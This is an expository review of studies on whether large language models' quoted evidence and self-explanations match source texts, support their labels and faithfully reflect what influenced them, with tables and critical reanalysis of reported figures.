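A large language model can label a text and point to evidence without a selector or an attribution method. Suppose someone gives it the ten-word film review and asks whether the review is positive and which words support the answer. The model might reply "positive" and quote "romance was enchanting". This looks like the output of the earlier systems, but the model generates the quotation one token at a time, like the rest of its reply, and nothing limits it to words in the review. It could also quote "the romance was enchanting from start to finish", which doesn't appear in the review.

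The quotation also may not have influenced the label. If the model writes the label first, the quotation cannot affect it. If the model writes the quotation first, it may affect the label, but the model may rely on the rest of the review instead. In Lei and colleagues' design, by contrast, the predictor receives only the selected words.

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) ask whether such quotations help someone check the model's answer, even if they don't show how the model reached it. They call this external faithfulness, which means that when the quotation is wrong, the label is likely to be wrong too. In their made-up example, a model removes a comment about a great barbecue because it contains a swear word. A moderator would have little reason to object to a written explanation that calls the word a personal attack,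 but would see at once from a quotation of the whole sentence that the writer wasn't attacking anyone.

### Does the quotation occur in the text?

Elbakian and Carton tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 texts from each of five datasets: MultiRC, SciFact, WikiAttack, a newer version of Evidence Inference, and HealthFC, which pairs health claims with clinical trial reports or systematic reviews. The prompt included two worked examples for each label. For the long documents in Evidence Inference and HealthFC, they used the GPT-4 Turbo variant.

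They counted a failure when the model returned no quotation that matched the source exactly. These are the failure rates when the prompt asked for the evidence first and then the label:

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| SciFact | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WikiAttack | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| HealthFC | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Evidence Inference | 40.3% | 25.0% |

Elbakian and Carton conclude that the models can mostly quote reliably, and suggest that long documents and the weaker Turbo variant explain the exceptions. But they define failure leniently. A reply with one genuine quotation and three invented ones counts as a success, so the table doesn't show what share of the quotations were genuine.

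In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked models to copy out the parts of Wikipedia articles that answer a search query. They checked each output against the article using the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that occurs in both in the same order. For GPT-4.1-mini on one collection, 70% of the 14,574 outputs had fewer than ten unmatched characters, and 89% had fewer than 100.

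This check is easy to pass because a subsequence can skip characters. Suppose a model quotes the film review as "the romance was thin". The first three words match, and the letters "t", "i" and "n" occur in that order in "enchanting", so only the "h" is unmatched, even though the misquotation reverses the critic's opinion. Requiring an exact match would reject it, but would also reject a genuine quotation with a changed comma.

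GPT-4 was released in 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Newer models may well quote long documents more accurately, but none of the studies discussed here measured this for a model released in 2026.

### Does asking for evidence change the label?

Elbakian and Carton also varied what the models had to produce, and compared label accuracy:

| Dataset | GPT-4: label only | Label, then evidence | Evidence, then label | Gemini: label only | Label, then evidence | Evidence, then label |
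|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.861 | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.874 |
| SciFact | 0.843 | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.820 | 0.837 | 0.841 |
| WikiAttack | 0.777 | 0.790 | 0.743 | 0.703 | 0.728 | 0.690 |
| HealthFC | 0.733 | 0.835 | 0.783 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.819 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.809 | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.839 | 0.831 |

Accuracy was higher in nine of ten comparisons when the prompt asked for evidence after the label. The quotations can't have caused this, because the model wrote them after the label. The request may still have helped, since the worked examples in the prompt now showed which parts of a document mattered. On every dataset except Evidence Inference, GPT-4 was less accurate when it had to quote evidence before giving the label.

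The apparent gains on the longest documents may also come from leaving out failures. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4's accuracy of 0.888 with evidence first is 159 right answers out of 179. The calculation excludes the other 121 articles, for which GPT-4 produced no valid quotation. To match the label-only accuracy of 0.809 on all 300 articles, it would have had to label about 84 of those 121 correctly, or 69%. If the articles it couldn't quote were also harder to label, the gain of eight points could disappear.

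Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *G-SHARE*, found that extracting evidence before answering made no difference to accuracy or macro-F1. Their system diagnoses the human errors behind incidents at Chinese nuclear power plants. It first extracts evidence from an incident report, then answers nine diagnostic questions, and finally checks that the answers are consistent with the diagnosis. Using the language model Qwen3-80B, it got 83.3% of the diagnoses right, with a macro-F1 over classes of 0.605, both with and without the evidence step.

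The test contained 30 reports, too few to rule out a modest effect. A score of 83.3% means 25 correct diagnoses. An expert had classified 23 of the 30 reports as violations of procedure, so a system that always answered "violation" would have scored 76.7%. Xiao and colleagues note that the reports are short, at roughly 30 to 120 Chinese characters, and that the model can probably find the important facts without a separate step. They recommend keeping the step because people can inspect its output. But they didn't score the extracted evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether it contains the right facts.

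### Quotations compared with human-marked evidence

For replies with at least one valid quotation, Elbakian and Carton scored the quotations against human-marked evidence, separately for right and wrong labels. These are GPT-4's scores with evidence first:

| Dataset | Precision: label right | Label wrong | Recall: label right | Label wrong | F1: label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
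| MultiRC | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| SciFact | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| WikiAttack | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| HealthFC | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

On all five datasets, evidence F1 is lower when the model's label is wrong, and the difference is statistically significant on all but HealthFC. A reader who finds a quotation unconvincing therefore has some reason to doubt the label.

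The huge gaps on SciFact and WikiAttack probably exaggerate the link between poor quotations and wrong labels. In both datasets, some texts have no marked evidence because the abstract says nothing about the claim or the comment contains no attack. If GPT-4 wrongly labels such a claim as supported and quotes a sentence, its precision is 0 because nobody marked that sentence. Recall would be zero divided by zero, and if the researchers counted this as 1, the wrong labels would show the high recall and very low precision seen in the table. The evidence score would then mostly reflect the label error. The smaller gaps on MultiRC and Evidence Inference are better evidence of the link.

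Gemini's evidence F1 on Evidence Inference seems to show no such link, at 0.83 when its label was right and 0.81 when it was wrong. Elbakian and Carton infer that Gemini found the evidence there but had trouble interpreting it. However, its mean precision and recall were 0.63 and 0.61 for right labels, and 0.39 and 0.41 for wrong ones. A document's F1 can't be higher than the average of its precision and recall, so the mean F1 must leave out some documents, perhaps those where Gemini's quotations didn't overlap with the human evidence. Judging by precision and recall, Gemini's quotations were considerably worse when its label was wrong.

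*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) reports a similar pattern for DeepSeek-R1, using written explanations instead of quotations. It compares the explanations with the weights of a simple linear classifier instead of human markings. These weights show which words in a text count for or against a label. On news articles, explanations for correct labels mentioned 53% of the top supporting words and 15% of the top opposing words. Explanations for wrong labels mentioned 47% and 25%.

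Patil suggests that wrong predictions come with explanations that cite misleading words. The scoring may produce much of this difference between correct and wrong predictions, since it appears to define support relative to the linear classifier's label. If the classifier correctly labels a text "business" and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels it "technology", the words DeepSeek-R1 cites for "technology" count as opposing words, even if they are the best available evidence for that label.

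### Search results: a label in one prompt, highlights in another

Saha and colleagues mainly studied whether language models can replace the people who judge search results. They used two collections of Wikipedia articles, covering 120 search queries in total, in which assessors had marked all the relevant text. One prompt asked whether an article was relevant, and a separate prompt with six worked examples asked for the relevant parts. The table gives results for the 2009 collection. The non-relevant articles are ones search systems had ranked in the top 100, and the highlighting scores come from the version of the prompt with longer example articles.

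| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Non-relevant articles rejected | Highlight precision | Highlight recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 78% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 81% | – | – |

Labels and evidence seem to conflict here if one counts only the relevant articles, where Llama has by far the best label score but worse highlights than GPT-4.1-mini. But Llama accepts nearly everything. Averaging the first two columns gives label scores of 60% for Llama and 69% for GPT-4.1-mini, which makes GPT-4.1-mini better at both tasks.

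Llama also highlighted text indiscriminately, marking more than half of the article in 81% of cases. Both models had more trouble when the relevant text was in several places. GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 0.62 for articles with one relevant passage and 0.50 for articles with several. Llama's precision also tended to be lower when only a small part of a long article was relevant.

GPT-4.1-mini rejected 39% of the relevant articles in the 2009 collection, but when asked to highlight the same articles, it replied that there was no relevant information in at most 7% of cases. It must have labelled roughly a third of the articles or more irrelevant under one prompt and highlighted relevant text in them under the other, an inconsistency that neither score measures. The highlighting prompt practically implies that there is something to find, and its worked examples all contained relevant text. The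 evidence a model gives on request is therefore not necessarily the reason for its label.

Worked examples also affect how precisely a model highlights. Saha and colleagues collected the articles on which both Llama and GPT-4.1-mini had a precision of 0.2 or less with every set of examples. On these articles in the 2009 collection, GPT-4o-mini's precision was between 0.19 and 0.25, against 0.07 to 0.08 for GPT-4.1-mini. This comparison favours GPT-4o-mini, because the researchers chose articles on which the other two models did poorly. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o-mini with itself. Its precision rose from 0.25 to 0.34 when the examples came from queries where only a small share of each article was relevant, which presumably made it more selective.

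### Missed evidence and misread evidence

A model can get a label wrong because it overlooked the important sentence or because it misunderstood it. Better searching can fix the first problem, and a closer rereading by the model or a person can fix the second. Elbakian and Carton give the example of a SciFact claim that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells. The abstract begins by saying that such cells can differ markedly, but GPT-4 answered that there was no information and quoted nothing. When the researchers showed it only that sentence, it correctly answered that the abstract contradicts the claim, so it had overlooked the evidence but could understand it.

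To classify errors in this way, they took the texts that a model had labelled wrongly and checked whether its quotations had covered most of the human-marked evidence, and whether it gave the right label when the prompt pointed out that evidence. The table counts the errors of GPT-4 and Gemini together.

| Dataset | Missed, right when shown | Missed, still wrong | Found, right when shown | Found, still wrong |
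|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 11 | 21 | 14 | 32 |
| SciFact | 14 | 17 | 54 | 13 |
| WikiAttack | 5 | 9 | 66 | 85 |
| HealthFC | 64 | 23 | 13 | 9 |
| Evidence Inference | 20 | 12 | 9 | 16 |

Elbakian and Carton attribute the errors in the first column to a failure to retrieve evidence and those in the last to a failure to interpret it. They think that in the third column the model found the right evidence but also picked up other text that misled it. The errors in the second column have no clear cause. Over all five datasets, the models had found the evidence in 311 of 507 errors (61%), so they seem to misinterpret evidence more often than they fail to find it.

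That conclusion depends on SciFact and WikiAttack, the same two datasets as before. If texts without marked evidence count as having perfect recall, every false alarm on WikiAttack falls in the "found" columns, although there was nothing to find. Showing the model an empty list of evidence also practically gives away the answer, which could explain the 54 SciFact errors it corrected. Without these two datasets, the models had found the evidence in only 93 of 244 errors (38%), so missing it was the more common problem. Many of these misses come from HealthFC, which has long documents and where both models' quotations matched the marked evidence poorly even when the label was right.

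Some corrections may also be due to chance. Both models' outputs were partly random, so a model might have corrected itself on a second attempt without any help. Repeating the original prompt would show how often this happens.

Elbakian and Carton also examined why models miss evidence, using all replies with low evidence recall, whether the label was right or wrong. For each text, they deleted the marked evidence and asked the model for the label again. In about two thirds of the 858 cases, the model still gave the right label. They take this to mean that the text contained other usable evidence, so the model hadn't really missed anything. This is partly the redundancy that Carton found in earlier work. But a model can also guess the right label without the evidence, as Glockner and colleagues' BERT did when it rejected false answers on MultiRC.

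In the remaining 291 cases, the model's label was wrong when the prompt didn't point out the evidence. When it did, the model was right in 234 of them (80%). Evidently, when the models overlooked evidence, it was seldom because they couldn't understand it.

### Testing faithfulness without access to the model's internals

Companies often offer their models only through an interface that returns text. Researchers then can't compute gradients or inspect attention, and may not see the probability of each label. They can still change the input and check whether the label changes.

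The simplest such test is to delete the words that the model quoted and ask for the label again in a new conversation. Elbakian and Carton instead deleted the evidence that people had marked. Their results show that the models depended on the marked text or something close to it, as GPT-4's accuracy on SciFact fell to 0.633 without it. As Patil notes, Madsen and others (2024) compared several kinds of self-explanation and found that their faithfulness depended heavily on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

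Redundancy limits this test, as it does for smaller classifiers. On news articles, Patil deleted the words that the linear classifier ranked as most supportive. After this deletion, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 85.4% after random words were deleted, and about 7% of its labels differed between the two conditions.

Inserting text avoids part of this problem because the researcher knows exactly what is new. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why Jordan did this, a model chooses "to be helpful". Suppose the researcher then inserts a word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the model now chooses "to take credit". If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the inserted word must have caused the switch,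 so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. A faithful explanation should leave the word out if it made no difference.

For each text, let *influence* be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let *mention* be 1 if the explanation refers to the inserted word and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two over many texts. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 30 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50. The correlation is 0.41. A model that mentions every insertion gets no credit, because its mentions don't distinguish the insertions that mattered from the ones that didn't.

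The test would be easy to apply to quotations, by checking whether any of them contains the inserted word. However, it covers only inserted words. A model could disclose the effect of "secretly" and still misreport which original words it relied on.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

A different approach is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this to compare attribution methods with explanations that models write themselves. They explained the answers of three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the questions had no answer in the passage. The test has four steps:

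1. The model answers a question about a passage.
2. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, sees the passage, the question and the answer, and predicts how the first model will answer another question about the same passage.
3. GPT-5-mini makes the prediction again, this time with an explanation of the first answer.
4. The explanation's score is the difference in accuracy between the two predictions.

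The attribution method changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. Hong and Roth put its results into fixed wording, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
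| Most important words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The most important sentence helped far more than the most important words, much as people checking facts find whole sentences more useful. Rewording the attribution made it more fluent but removed nearly all the benefit, presumably because it lost information. An explanation written after the answer helped only a little. This method is the closest to asking for a label and then its evidence.

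Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but not only because it describes the model. Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 on average. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage that helps predict any of the models' answers. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question was when the Eastern office was founded, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

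A second test supports the result for reasoning but not for attributions. Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, with or without explanations in the training data. Only reasoning written before the answer consistently improved the imitation. Both tests measure what helps a machine, and people may use explanations differently.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

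Cheah and colleagues turned their insertion test into a training method for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The models wrote free-text explanations for tasks that included e-SNLI and questions about social situations. The researchers inserted either single words, such as "secretly", or hints, such as a teacher's opinion about the right answer. They chose the insertions so that half changed the model's answer and half didn't.

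They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between these answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. Although the models had learned to recognise an influence, they rarely mentioned the words that had influenced a decision when asked to explain it.

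The second kind of training rewarded the explanations directly. The model wrote 16 explanations for each text. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Training made the rewarded explanations more probable. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The paper also reports 0.66 and 0.61 for hints, but it gives the same figures for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a copying error.

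The improvement carried over to other question collections, but mostly not to other kinds of insertion. Llama trained only on inserted words reached a correlation of 0.18 on hints. Qwen showed no such effect, and neither model improved on words after training on hints. A trained model may therefore still fail to report influences that its training didn't cover.

The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. A short explanation is safer under the reward because it is less likely to mention a harmless word by accident, but it also gives readers less to check. Explanations that correctly mentioned an insertion didn't copy noticeably more of the text than before, so the models weren't mentioning the word just by repeating the question.

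Part of the gain may not be due to better explanations. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers and used that record throughout training. If the model's decisions shifted during training, it may have been rewarded for explaining decisions it no longer made. Or, as they point out, its decisions may have drifted towards the old record, which would raise the score without improving the explanations. They propose updating the record at every training step. They also didn't measure how training affected the models' accuracy on the tasks, so it's unknown whether accuracy fell as the explanations became more faithful.
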